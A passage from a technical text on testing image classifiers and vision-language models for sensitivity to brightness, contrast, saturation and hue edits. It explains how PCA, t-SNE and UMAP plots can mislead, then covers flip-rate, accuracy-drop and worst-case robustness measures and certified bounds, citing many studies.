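| Photograph F | (9, 0, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Photograph G | (−12, 0, 0) | 12 | 12 |

The points vary most along the first coordinate and least along the third, so PCA plots the first two and drops the third. The plot retains 92 per cent of the variance, the sum of the squared distances from the average, but it shows photographs B and C exactly on top of the original and the edited copy some way off. When all three coordinates are used, the copy is the original's nearest neighbour.

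A PCA plot can thus support the claim that an edit moved the representation by at least a certain amount. It can't show that another photograph is nearer to the original than the edited copy is, because that photograph may be far from the original along components the plot leaves out. Wu and colleagues' claim about neighbours depends on this comparison.

The share of variance gives a rough idea of how much the plot leaves out. If it is 30 per cent, squared distances on the page average 30 per cent of the full squared distances, and the typical distance on the page is a little over half its true length. Wu and colleagues don't report the share for their plot. The share is an average over all pairs of points, so even a high one is a poor guide to any single pair, as photograph B illustrates.

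A two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the information in higher-dimensional data. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) gives the example of ten clusters in ten dimensions, all equally far from one another. In two dimensions, at most three points can be equally far from one another, and many of the ten clusters overlapped in the PCA plot.

The plane also depends on which pictures go into the calculation. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, tested this with measurements of 6,188 cells from a worm. The original PCA plot showed several paths of cell development. After they duplicated a few unusual cells, adding 1 per cent to the data, only one path was still clearly visible. In the plot by Wu and colleagues, the four edited copies make up 7 per cent of the points. If one copy's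 logits moved very far, that movement alone could determine one of the plot's two axes.

### t-SNE and neighbour probabilities

t-SNE uses the full distances, but it converts them into probabilities before drawing anything. For each picture *i*, it gives every other picture *j* the probability

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*D*ᵢⱼ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*D*ᵢₖ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²),

where *D*ᵢⱼ is the full distance and the sum covers all pictures except *i*. The probability falls quickly with distance, at a rate that depends on the width *σ*ᵢ.

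The user sets the widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each picture. More exactly, the perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy of the probabilities, measured in bits, so it equals 10 if ten pictures share the probability equally. The program adjusts each *σ*ᵢ until the probabilities around that picture have the chosen perplexity.

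In the example with eight pictures, a width of 3 around the original gives the edited copy a probability of 41 per cent and photographs B and C 27 per cent each, while the other four share about 5 per cent. The perplexity is about 3.5. Unlike PCA, t-SNE starts with the correct order of neighbours in this example.

The next step averages the two directions, so that *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n* for *n* pictures. On the page, a similar formula converts each distance *d*ᵢⱼ into

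*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *d*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *d*ₖₗ²)⁻¹,

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different points. The program then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

cost = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ).

t-SNE heavily penalizes layouts that put close neighbours far apart on the page, but it penalizes changes in the distances between dissimilar pictures only lightly. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) describes the method as giving priority to local structure while allowing large distances to be distorted. The search usually ends at a layout that no small move can improve, which need not be the best one, so a different starting layout can give a different plot.

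Even short distances on the page do not show how close two pictures are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between the original pictures leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the first formula by the same factor, which cancels. Lee and Verleysen studied this property, and Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) build on it in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

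For example, suppose an edited copy is 1 away from its original and another photograph of the same class is 2 away. Adding 1,000 to all the squared distances in the dataset changes these distances to 31.64 and 31.69. The edited copy was half as far from the original as the other photograph was, and now it is almost exactly as far. t-SNE can produce the same plot in both cases, so the plot can't show how far an edit moves a picture compared with a change of photograph, which is the most important comparison here.

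### UMAP and the neighbour graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP in *UMAP* (2018). It begins by linking each picture to its *k* nearest neighbours in the full space, usually 15. The tutorial by Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, sets out the remaining steps. A link from picture *i* to its neighbour *j* has the strength

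*v*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−(*D*ᵢⱼ − *r*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. The program chooses the scale *s*ᵢ so that the strengths of the *k* links add up to log₂ *k*. It then combines the links in the two directions:

*v*ᵢⱼ = *v*(*j*|*i*) + *v*(*i*|*j*) − *v*(*j*|*i*) × *v*(*i*|*j*).

Two points at a distance *d*ᵢⱼ on the page have a similarity of *w*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *a* *d*ᵢⱼ²ᵇ), where *a* and *b* depend on how tightly the user allows points to pack. UMAP's published cost is

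−Σ [*v*ᵢⱼ log *w*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *v*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − *w*ᵢⱼ)].

The first part pulls linked pictures together, and the second pushes the others apart. To save time, the program calculates this repulsion for only a few randomly chosen points at each step. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) shows that this shortcut changes the loss the program actually minimises, so the plot mainly reflects which pictures are linked, not how strong the links are. The paper advises researchers to check by experiment anything they notice in a UMAP plot.

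In the example with eight pictures and *k* = 3, the original's nearest neighbour is the edited copy, at a distance of 3. Its link has a strength of 1, and the links to photographs B and C, at a distance of 4, have a strength of 0.29. The link to the nearest neighbour would have a strength of 1 even if that neighbour were 300 away, because the formula subtracts the nearest neighbour's distance from each distance. A short distance on a UMAP plot therefore suggests at most that one picture is among the other's nearest neighbours, while a long distance suggests that it is not, though its length means little.

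### Jumps that come from the plot

A plot meant to reveal discontinuity in a classifier should not introduce jumps of its own. PCA adds none, because each plotted coordinate is a weighted sum of the logits, so a small change in the logits always causes a small change in the plot. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) reports that t-SNE and UMAP can introduce such jumps.

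To show this, they had to define what it means to move a single point. t-SNE lays out all the points together and has no formula for the position of a new one. Liu, Ma and Zhong therefore freeze the existing layout, add one new input *x*, and find the position *y* on the page where it adds least to the cost:

*f*(*x*) = the *y* that minimises *L*(*y*; *x*).

This gives every possible input a position, so one can move *x* gradually and watch where *f*(*x*) goes.

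Suppose that *x* moves in a straight line from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another. Near the middle of the path, the loss often has two minima, one beside each cluster in the plot. The minimum beside the first cluster may be slightly deeper than the other at 49 per cent of the way and slightly shallower at 51 per cent. The new point then jumps across the gap between the clusters, although its logits have hardly changed.

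Liu, Ma and Zhong call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because it makes points that lie between two clusters look like clear members of one of them. In a plot of one class, it could separate an edited copy from its original if the class has two groups, such as close-ups and distant views. They also describe fracture-inducing discontinuities, which break a continuous region into small false clusters and mostly occur at low perplexity. These could also separate the copy from its original, by placing them in different false clusters.

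Liu, Ma and Zhong propose a diagnostic score for each fault. The perturbation score measures how far a point moves in the plot when they shift its input by a moderate amount in several directions. A high score is a sign of an overconfidence-inducing jump nearby. The singularity score measures how sensitive the point is to an extremely small shift, using the curvature of the loss around it. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, even a tiny change in the input can move the point a long way, which is typical of fractures.

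They tested the perturbation score on features from an image classifier, adding pictures that belonged to none of its classes. t-SNE placed many of these inside the clusters of familiar classes, and the score helped identify them. An unusual-looking edited copy could end up in a cluster in the same way. The scores have less software support for UMAP than for t-SNE. *MEDAL* (2026), which compares several such diagnostics, left the singularity score out of its UMAP tests because the available package supports only t-SNE.

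Bergam and colleagues prove that tiny changes to a whole dataset can produce very different t-SNE plots. For any two layouts at which t-SNE could stop for a given number of points, such as one with two tight clusters and one with a shapeless cloud, there are two datasets that can lead to these layouts and whose squared distances between points differ by less than 1 per cent, or any other chosen limit. In a demonstration with 200 points, all almost equally far apart, changes within 1 per cent produced strikingly different t-SNE plots. UMAP was also very unstable on these datasets.

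The proof uses datasets constructed so that all the distances are nearly equal, so it doesn't show that every t-SNE plot is this fragile. But distances between high-dimensional points are often nearly equal, and this is plausibly true of photographs of a single class, which lack the large differences found between classes. A tester can check by dividing the largest distance between any two of the 54 points by the smallest. If the ratio is close to 1, there is little reason to trust the layout.

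Adding a single point can also change a plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two clusters clearly. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. With so many dimensions, most points were closer to the average than to any other point in their own cluster, so t-SNE gave the added point much of their neighbour probability. The single point barely changed the PCA plot and affected UMAP less than t-SNE.

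This could happen when an edit washes out a photograph. The edited copy's logits might be close to the average of its class, and the copy could then become the nearest neighbour of many other photographs. Adding it to the plot would rearrange the points, including the one for the original. A tester who compares plots with and without the copy might mistake the rearrangement for an effect of the edit on the classifier.

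### Movements that a plot can hide

A real movement may also not show up in a plot. This happens in PCA if an edit moves the logits at right angles to the plotted plane, and it can happen in t-SNE because the movement is too large.

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and all other points by the largest distance among those other points, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. They prove that when there are many points, t-SNE can't stop at a layout where this number is much above 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the full space. This is because every point's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1, so even a picture far from all the others has neighbours, and t-SNE places it near some of them.

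The limit was much tighter in their experiments, where t-SNE seldom drew an outlier with a value above 0.2 and sometimes placed one in the middle of the other points. On records of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the fraudulent users from the honest ones, while t-SNE mixed the two groups. An edit that moved an image's logits far outside its class could similarly look harmless on a t-SNE plot.

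In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) nevertheless rate both methods as more suitable than PCA for finding outliers. They rely mainly on a user study by Xia and colleagues, in which people found outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. The two findings are compatible if the outliers in the user study were moderate, because a t-SNE plot may show a point just outside a cluster as separate even though it hides an extreme one among the other points. A tester doesn't know in advance how far an edit will move a picture, so the proof is a better guide here than how well viewers did on average.

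A flat plot cannot preserve every arrangement of neighbours, because a point on a plane can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. Suppose a tester makes eight copies of a photograph by increasing and decreasing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, one at a time. Each edit moves the logits a distance of 1, opposite edits move them in opposite directions, and edits to different properties move them at right angles to each other. Every copy is then 1 away from the original and at least 1.41 away from every other copy. The original is the nearest neighbour of all eight, but any flat plot will show at least two of them with a different nearest neighbour. A reader could wrongly conclude that the edits had moved those copies' logits closer to another image's than to the original's.

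### Why agreement between plots is not enough

Wu and colleagues stress that all three of their plots gave the same result. But the plots use the same photograph, four copies and network, so they are not independent tests. t-SNE and UMAP also share the basic approach of attracting neighbours and repelling other points. If the photograph was unusual, all three plots could mislead in the same way.

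Agreement between repeated runs is not conclusive either. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), Nylund, Correll and Padilla ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, with the same settings but different random numbers. For some datasets, the plots changed so much that viewers would count different numbers of clusters, while for others they hardly changed. One stable case was a set of points drawn from a three-dimensional bell curve. The plots kept showing the same dense and sparse patches, which came from chance variation in the sample rather than structure in the underlying distribution.

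They recommend adding a little noise to the data before each run, aligning the resulting plots and taking the median position of each point. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the false patches and had little effect on the plots' average quality. More noise made the local neighbourhoods less accurate, which would be a serious problem for a test that relies on an original's nearest neighbours.

Hasan and colleagues compared methods on five datasets and similarly concluded that a method can do well on the original data but still give unstable results. t-SNE usually preserved neighbourhoods better than UMAP, but a small amount of noise blurred the paths in the t-SNE plot of the worm cells.

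Researchers often misread such plots. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Papers often used the two methods for tasks that they don't suit, such as judging distances between clusters, and 44 per cent of all 136 papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the 12 plot users interviewed said that they chose UMAP partly because reviewers might criticise an alternative. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) also found misinterpretation to be common in 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business.

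Wu and colleagues avoided the most common mistake by asking which points were nearest to the original. Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP better than other methods for finding neighbours, but that comparison is an average over many points. *FADEx* (2026), which presents a measure of distortion, shows that accuracy can differ greatly between two points in the same plot. One point's true nearest neighbours stayed together on the page, while another's were scattered widely across it. A conclusion about one photograph therefore needs evidence that the plot is accurate around that photograph.

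### Perplexity with 54 points

The default perplexity in scikit-learn, a Python library, is 30. That is a small neighbourhood in a dataset of thousands of pictures, but with only 54 pictures it means that more than half of the others count as neighbours of each one. At the highest possible value, 53, all the probabilities are equal and the plot contains no information about the distances.

To see how the setting affects edited copies, suppose that an original has four such copies at a distance of 5 and 49 same-class photographs at a distance of 10. The table gives the four copies' combined share of the original's neighbour probability.

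| Perplexity | Share of the four copies | Share of the 49 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 15 | 71 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 30 | 47 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 50 | 18 per cent | 82 per cent |

At the default setting, more than half of the probability goes to photographs that are twice as far from the original as its copies are. This makes the attraction between the original and its copies weaker than expected from their distances, so other photographs can more easily end up between them.

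The shares would be the same if the copies were at a distance of 9.9 instead of 5, because the program sets the width to reach the chosen perplexity, and here the result depends only on how many pictures are in the nearer group. Low perplexity can therefore mislead too, by making four copies look like a tight group around their original when they are barely nearer than the other photographs.

Singularity scores tend to be high at low perplexity, where fractures are common, and to fall as perplexity rises. Liu, Ma and Zhong suggest choosing a perplexity near the point where the scores level off. With only 54 points, the curve may be too noisy to show that point clearly, so a tester should show plots for several values, such as 5, 10 and 15. The tester should also show UMAP plots for several neighbour counts, because the default of 15 links each picture to more than a quarter of the others.

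A larger set of photographs would help more than careful tuning. ImageNet's training set has enough pictures per class that a perplexity of 30 would cover only a small neighbourhood. But the network was trained on those pictures, so its logits for them may be closer together than its logits for new ones. The tester would therefore need to choose the originals from the training set too, or collect new photographs of the class.

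### A safer way to plot

The tester should calculate the neighbour ranks in the full space, as described earlier, before drawing any plot. For the experiment by Wu and colleagues, this means sorting 53 distances. If a copy has rank 1 in the full space but appears far from its original in the plot, the plot has misplaced that copy. Writing each copy's full-space rank beside its point lets readers see such conflicts. The plot and the ranks should both use the same logits, with each picture's average logit subtracted.

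A PCA plot should include the share of total variance that the plotted components capture. It should also include how much of the distance between the original image and each adjusted copy the plot leaves out, because the overall share may not apply to those pairs.

For t-SNE and UMAP, the tester should fit the map to the unedited photographs alone, then add the copies without moving the original points. Otherwise the copies influence the layout used to judge them. For PCA, the tester places a copy by applying the old *m* and *W* to its logits. For t-SNE, the tester can use the frozen map of Liu, Ma and Zhong, and common UMAP software can place new points on an existing map.

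This procedure still needs a control, because the program places the original together with all the other photographs but adds each copy alone. An exact duplicate of the original, added in the same way as the copies, should land on or very near the original. If it doesn't, a copy that the edit hardly changed might also land away from the original. A frozen map can also hide movement, because a PCA plane fitted without the copies may leave out the direction in which an edit moves them.

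The tester should repeat the t-SNE and UMAP plots with several random seeds, several perplexities or neighbour counts, and a little added noise. Hasan and colleagues suggest checking each plot for trustworthiness and continuity. Trustworthiness measures the extent to which a point's neighbours in the plot are also its neighbours in the full space. Continuity, which is unrelated to semantic continuity, measures the extent to which its neighbours in the full space remain neighbours in the plot. Both give a value for each point, so the tester can report them for the original and its copies instead of relying on the average for the whole plot.

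One photograph can illustrate a result but can't establish it. A tester with 1,000 randomly chosen originals could show one whose copy has the median rank and another from the worst tenth, and label each. A simpler plot can show all 1,000 at once, with one dot per original. The horizontal axis gives the original's median full distance to the 49 same-class photographs, and the vertical axis gives its full distance to the edited copy. Dots above the diagonal are originals whose edited copies are farther away than a typical same-class photograph. Both distances are measured in the full space, so no projection can create or hide a jump.

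## Counting changed outputs on edited images

Wu and colleagues report that networks sometimes misclassify edited copies, which could mean one picture in ten or one in a thousand. A tester can measure the rate using only the model's labels and probabilities before and after each edit, so the test is possible even for models that give no access to their inner layers.

### Accuracy drop, flip rate and confidence

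The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the edited copies, in percentage points. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. The two can differ widely, as these invented results for 1,000 photographs show.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 180 | 240 |
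| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 76 per cent before and after, so the drop is zero. Yet 60 answers went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. If another 60 went from one wrong label to a different wrong label, the flip rate is 18 per cent. In general,

accuracy drop = share that goes from right to wrong − share that goes from wrong to right.

Many studies count only the harmful changes. Zimmerli and colleagues divide the number of answers that go from right to wrong by the number that were right at first, which gives 60/760, or 7.9 per cent, in the example. They call this the attack success rate, but "right-to-wrong rate" is clearer because some of their edits are random rather than attacks. For test sets without matching originals, they estimate the rate by dividing the accuracy drop by the original accuracy. In 684 cases where they knew the true rate, the estimate was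 3.09 percentage points too low on average because it does not account for errors that an edit corrects.

Studies also divide the number of changed outputs by different totals. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports two harmful flip rates for the same model and edit, 4.0 and 4.4 per cent. The figures agree if the first is a share of all questions and the second is a share of the roughly 90 per cent that the model answered correctly before the edit.

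A small drop can easily be due to chance. If *r* is the share of all *n* images that goes from right to wrong and *w* the share that goes from wrong to right, the margin of error of the drop is about

1.96 × √((*r* + *w* − (*r* − *w*)²) / *n*).

For the table, this is 2.1 percentage points, so the true drop could be anywhere from −2 to +2 points. Even a real change in the predicted label isn't always an error, because ImageNet pictures often have two acceptable labels.

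The third measure, the change in confidence, shows movement that has not yet changed the label. Its simplest form is the change in the probability of the label that the model gave the original. Another form uses the entropy of all the probabilities, divided by its maximum:

*S* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*,

where *K* is the number of possible answers. *S* is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one answer and 1 if it divides it equally. Suppose that an edit changes the probabilities of four answers from 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent to 40, 20, 20 and 20. The label stays the same, but its probability falls by 30 points and *S* rises from 0.68 to 0.96.

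### ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and their ageing

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made such tests routine in 2019 with two sets of altered ImageNet pictures. One of them, ImageNet-C, contains the validation photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Brightness is in its weather group, and contrast is in its digital group with JPEG compression. Saturation is one of four extra corruptions outside the main score, and hue is not tested. The main score is calculated by dividing a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's and averaging the 15 results. Since only two of the 15 are photometric edits, the score is a poor measure of how a model handles brightness and contrast unless a paper also reports those results separately.

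ImageNet-P contains short sequences in which a picture changes gradually, for example by becoming brighter. Its main measure is how often the label flips, or differs between neighbouring frames. A model that labels five frames cat, cat, dog, cat and cat flips at two of the four steps, but comparing only the first and last frames would show no change. The method is therefore well suited to finding ranges where a small edit changes the model's output sharply.

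Modern models do so well on ImageNet-C that it no longer separates them clearly. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, attribute this to training data. Web image collections such as LAION include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on them has already been trained on similar distortions. Li and colleagues searched LAION and easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. They also measured the distance between the average features of the collections, which was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their own test set of six deliberately artificial distortions.

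A model whose outputs stay the same on brightened images tolerates brightening, even if it learned to do so by training on such images. How it learned this matters little for a claim about semantic discontinuity, but it does matter when someone uses a high ImageNet-C score to predict how the model will handle a change that was rare in its training data.

The luminance checkerboard is the LAION-C test most similar to a brightness edit. It divides the picture into cells and alternately changes their brightness. One large vision transformer, pretrained on LAION, sorted 88.2 per cent of these pictures correctly into 16 classes, compared with 99.8 per cent of undistorted pictures. Its accuracy on the other five distortions ranged from 24.6 to 69.8 per cent. After further training on the distortions, it reached 97.8 per cent on the checkerboard, so nearly all the pictures still contained enough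 information to identify the object. Unlike a uniform change of brightness, the checkerboard also creates false edges.

### Random edits of all four properties

Zimmerli and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on the four photometric edits. They applied each edit separately to all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, with a random strength for each picture, and tested 36 models. With this many pictures, sampling error is small. For a ResNet-50, which labelled 80 per cent of the originals correctly, a right-to-wrong rate near 15 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points.

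They edited the images with Kornia, whose "contrast" edit multiplies every pixel value, and used factors from 0.1 to 1.9. They multiplied saturation by factors in the same range and rotated hue by up to 180 degrees in either direction. For brightness, they describe adding between 0.3 and 1.7, where 1 is the full range of pixel values. That would turn half the pictures pure white, which can't be reconciled with right-to-wrong rates near 10 per cent. Kornia's random brightness function subtracts 1 from its setting, so the true range was probably −0.7 to 0.7, or up to 178 levels darker or brighter.

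The table gives right-to-wrong rates in per cent for seven of the models and the average for all 36.

| Model | Hue | Saturation | Multiplying pixel values | Adding to pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI's training data) | 27.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 20.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| DINOv2, smallest | 7.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
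| DINOv2, largest | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Swin V2-L | 6.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| ViT-MAE | 33.6 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| Average of 36 models | 13.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 11.5 |

Hue and added brightness did far more harm than the other two edits in every model. Hue did the most harm in 27 of the 36 models. Added brightness did the most in eight, including all five DINO models, and one CLIP model had equal rates for both. ResNet-50, the network in Wu and colleagues' main comparison, kept more than 97 per cent of its correct answers when the saturation or the multiplier changed, even though some pictures became almost grey or black. This is strong evidence that not every change of this kind disrupts a classifier.

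The high rates for hue and added brightness are harder to interpret because those edits were so large. Half of the hue shifts exceeded a quarter of the circle, and only one in five was smaller than 0.1, Wu and colleagues' mildest setting. If the reading of the brightness range is right, nearly two thirds of the pictures became darker or brighter by more than 64 levels, Wu and colleagues' strongest setting. At the extreme, adding 178 levels turns every value above 76 into pure white. People probably couldn't have recognised some of the pictures that models got wrong either. Zimmerli and colleagues tested their geometric masks on human viewers but did not test these edits. They also report only one rate for the whole range of each edit, so readers can't tell whether flips begin at 10 levels or at 100.

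Differences between models are more informative, because all 36 received edits from the same ranges. The smallest DINOv2 model has slightly fewer parameters than ResNet-50 but half its right-to-wrong rate for hue. Within the DINOv2 family, the rate falls as the models get larger, from 7.0 to 4.3, 2.5 and 2.1 per cent. Training on more pictures doesn't guarantee a low rate. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on two billion pictures had a rate of 23.9 per cent for hue, whereas Swin-L, listed as trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million, had 7.2 per cent.

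The fitted trends show the same pattern. Across all their tests, Zimmerli and colleagues found that the right-to-wrong rate was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually train on more data, and a fit that included both factors gave reductions of only 0.5 points for data and 12.5 for size. These trends average six groups of tests, only one of which covers photometric edits, so they may not hold for brightness or hue alone.

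Some of the variation in flip rates probably comes from how close the pictures were to a decision boundary before editing. ViT-MAE and the CLIP ViT-B/32 in the table have the highest rates and are also among the least accurate on unedited pictures, at 52.3 and 59.6 per cent. Less accurate models tend to have smaller margins, so the same shift in the logits changes more labels. A tester could separate the effect of small margins from that of larger logit shifts by comparing flip rates among pictures with similar original margins.

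### Models that answer questions about pictures

Saxena and colleagues tested vision-language models with 49 kinds of image alteration, most of them at three strengths. Their main results cover nine models and 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test of visual understanding. In their most quoted comparison, severe darkening lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while the mildest glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The darkening multiplied every pixel value by 0.1, so white became a very dark grey. Glass blur imitates frosted glass by locally displacing pixels, and people hardly notice it at the mildest setting.

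Their brightness figures don't all agree. For the three Qwen models, they report an average accuracy drop of 3.99 points after severe darkening, but only 2.7, 4.0 and 2.5 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. The average drop can't be larger than the average of those three figures, which is about 3.1. The comparison with glass blur still holds, because it also holds for each model's flip rates.

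| Alteration on MMBench | Answers that went from right to wrong, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Severe darkening | 2.5 to 6.6 per cent |
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.8 to 4.3 per cent |
| Mildest glass blur | 7.9 to 14.2 per cent |

Darkening turned an average of 4.2 per cent of the nine models' answers from right to wrong, more than twice the reported accuracy drop of 1.6 points. If both figures are right, darkening also corrected about 2.6 per cent of answers. For a single model with these rates, the margin of error of the drop would be about 1.7 points, so a 1.6-point drop could be due to chance.

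Saxena and colleagues don't give average drops for hue, saturation and contrast, but none of the three was among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench, at any strength. Turning the pictures grey changed 4.6 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 1.5 per cent from wrong to right. For swapping the colour channels, the figures were 4.5 and 1.2 per cent. Not all of the new wrong answers are errors in the sense used here. If a question asks for the colour of a shirt, greyscale removes the answer, so the edit fails the label test.

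Other colour changes can do much more damage than darkening, even when they also apply the same rule to every pixel and keep objects in place. Solarising, which inverts only the pixel values above a threshold, caused a drop of 5.6 points at its mildest setting, and inverting the whole picture caused a drop of 10.1. This may be because darkening keeps the order from dark to light, while inversion reverses it.

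The effects were much smaller on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. Greyscale lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and channel swapping had no effect on average. However, removing the picture lowered accuracy by just 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Edits will have little effect on a model that hardly uses the picture, so testers also need to run such models without pictures as a control.

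Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at probabilities as well as answers in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, a revision of a 2025 paper. Their test set, Bench-C, pairs 849 questions with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They tested 13 models on it and sorted the answers by whether they were right before and after the corruption.

| Before and after | Share of all answers |
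|---|---|
| Right, then right | 39.9 per cent |
| Right, then wrong | 12.0 per cent |
| Wrong, then right | 4.8 per cent |
| Wrong, then wrong | 43.2 per cent |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but the models changed their answers in about 24 per cent of cases, including changes from one wrong answer to another. These rates are higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept those on which the answers of three small models varied with the strength of the corruption.

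They also warn that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable. Some wrong answers become right, while many answers that stay right receive a lower probability. However, all 13 models lost accuracy on average, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points, and answers that stayed right lost only about 1.9 points of probability on average. Saxena and colleagues measured gains after mild and moderate darkening, but only of 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions out of 869. In Bench-C, blur did the most harm to initially correct answers. The published averages do not separate brightness from the other photometric changes, so the warning about probabilities remains untested for the four edits individually.

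### Average case and worst case

All the rates so far describe an edit of fixed or random strength. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisMoDAI*, a tool for exploring such tests, give the usual definition of corruption robustness as an average:

average-case accuracy = E₍c₎ [ P( *F*(*c*(*x*)) = *y* ) ].

Here *c* is an edit drawn at random, *x* a picture, *y* its correct label and *F*(*c*(*x*)) the label that the model gives the edited picture. The worst-case version asks for the right answer at every permitted setting:

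worst-case accuracy = P( *F*(*c*(*x*)) = *y* for every *c* ).

Suppose a tester edits 100 pictures at 20 brightness settings each, and 5 per cent of the 2,000 copies receive a wrong label. Worst-case accuracy is 95 per cent if all the errors come from five pictures that fail at every setting, but zero if each picture fails at exactly one setting. The average error is the same in both cases, so it can be low while the worst-case error is high when different pictures fail at different settings.

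The full hue circle contains many distinct colours, so a picture has many chances to fail. If every picture had a 14.6 per cent chance of failing at a random hue, the average for ResNet-50, and ten hues were independent tries, 79 per cent of pictures would fail at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because the tries are not independent when neighbouring hues look alike and some pictures are far from any decision boundary.

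In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran searched for shifts of hue and saturation that would make a model misclassify each picture. Zimmerli and colleagues report that this cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10 per cent, the level of guessing among ten classes. A model can score below that level because the search keeps any setting that produces an error, while a guesser would get only one try per picture. The result shows that most pictures had at least one harmful shift within a very wide range, but not that typical or small shifts are harmful. Subtracting it from the ImageNet rates above wouldn't isolate the effect of searching, because the networks, pictures and permitted changes differ.

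In a later paper, *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Lei Hsiung and colleagues search over hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation together. Adding another edit can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it the same, provided that "no change" remains an option. But combined edits can also take a picture beyond the limits that human viewers have confirmed for each edit separately. A moderate increase in brightness followed by a moderate increase in contrast, for example, may clip most of a pale object, so raters need to see the combinations too.

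A tester can find the exact worst case for brightness alone by running every setting, since an ordinary image file allows only 65 whole-number settings from 32 levels darker to 32 levels brighter. Four edits with 65 settings each would give about 18 million combinations per picture. A search that tests only some of them may find a harmful combination, but if it doesn't, one may still exist.

Certified bounds fill this gap by proving that no setting in a range changes the label. The simplest kind uses the margin between the two highest logits. If the margin is *m* at one setting and cannot change by more than *K* per unit of brightness, the label cannot change at any brightness less than *m*/*K* away. Model A from the first section has a score of 4 at a brightness of 0.50 and a steepest slope of 100, so its label is guaranteed up to 0.54, exactly where the score reaches zero. For large networks,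 the known limits on the slope are usually so loose that the guaranteed range is tiny.

Randomised smoothing avoids the need for such a limit. Linyi Li and colleagues published a method called TSS in 2021 that applies it to brightness and contrast, among other changes. The program classifies many copies of a picture with random settings and takes the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, the program can calculate a size below which no shift in the settings will change the result. This guarantee covers the voting system, not the original network, and it holds only with a high chosen probability because the program estimates the vote from a sample. The guarantee also depends on two successive edits being equivalent to a single edit of the same kind. Clipping can make this untrue, so the guarantee may not cover pictures with many values at 0 or 255.

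A certificate and a search approach the true value from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy after a search.

If a tester certifies 60 per cent of pictures for a range of contrast and a search finds errors in 25 per cent, worst-case accuracy lies between 60 and 75 per cent, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong. Both figures must refer to the same classifier and the same range. The average flip rate estimates how often a user should expect outputs to change, if the settings in practice resemble those in the test. Uniformly random hue shifts almost certainly don't resemble those in practice, because cameras and lamps rarely make a red car look turquoise.

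## Testing with photographs from different cameras and lighting

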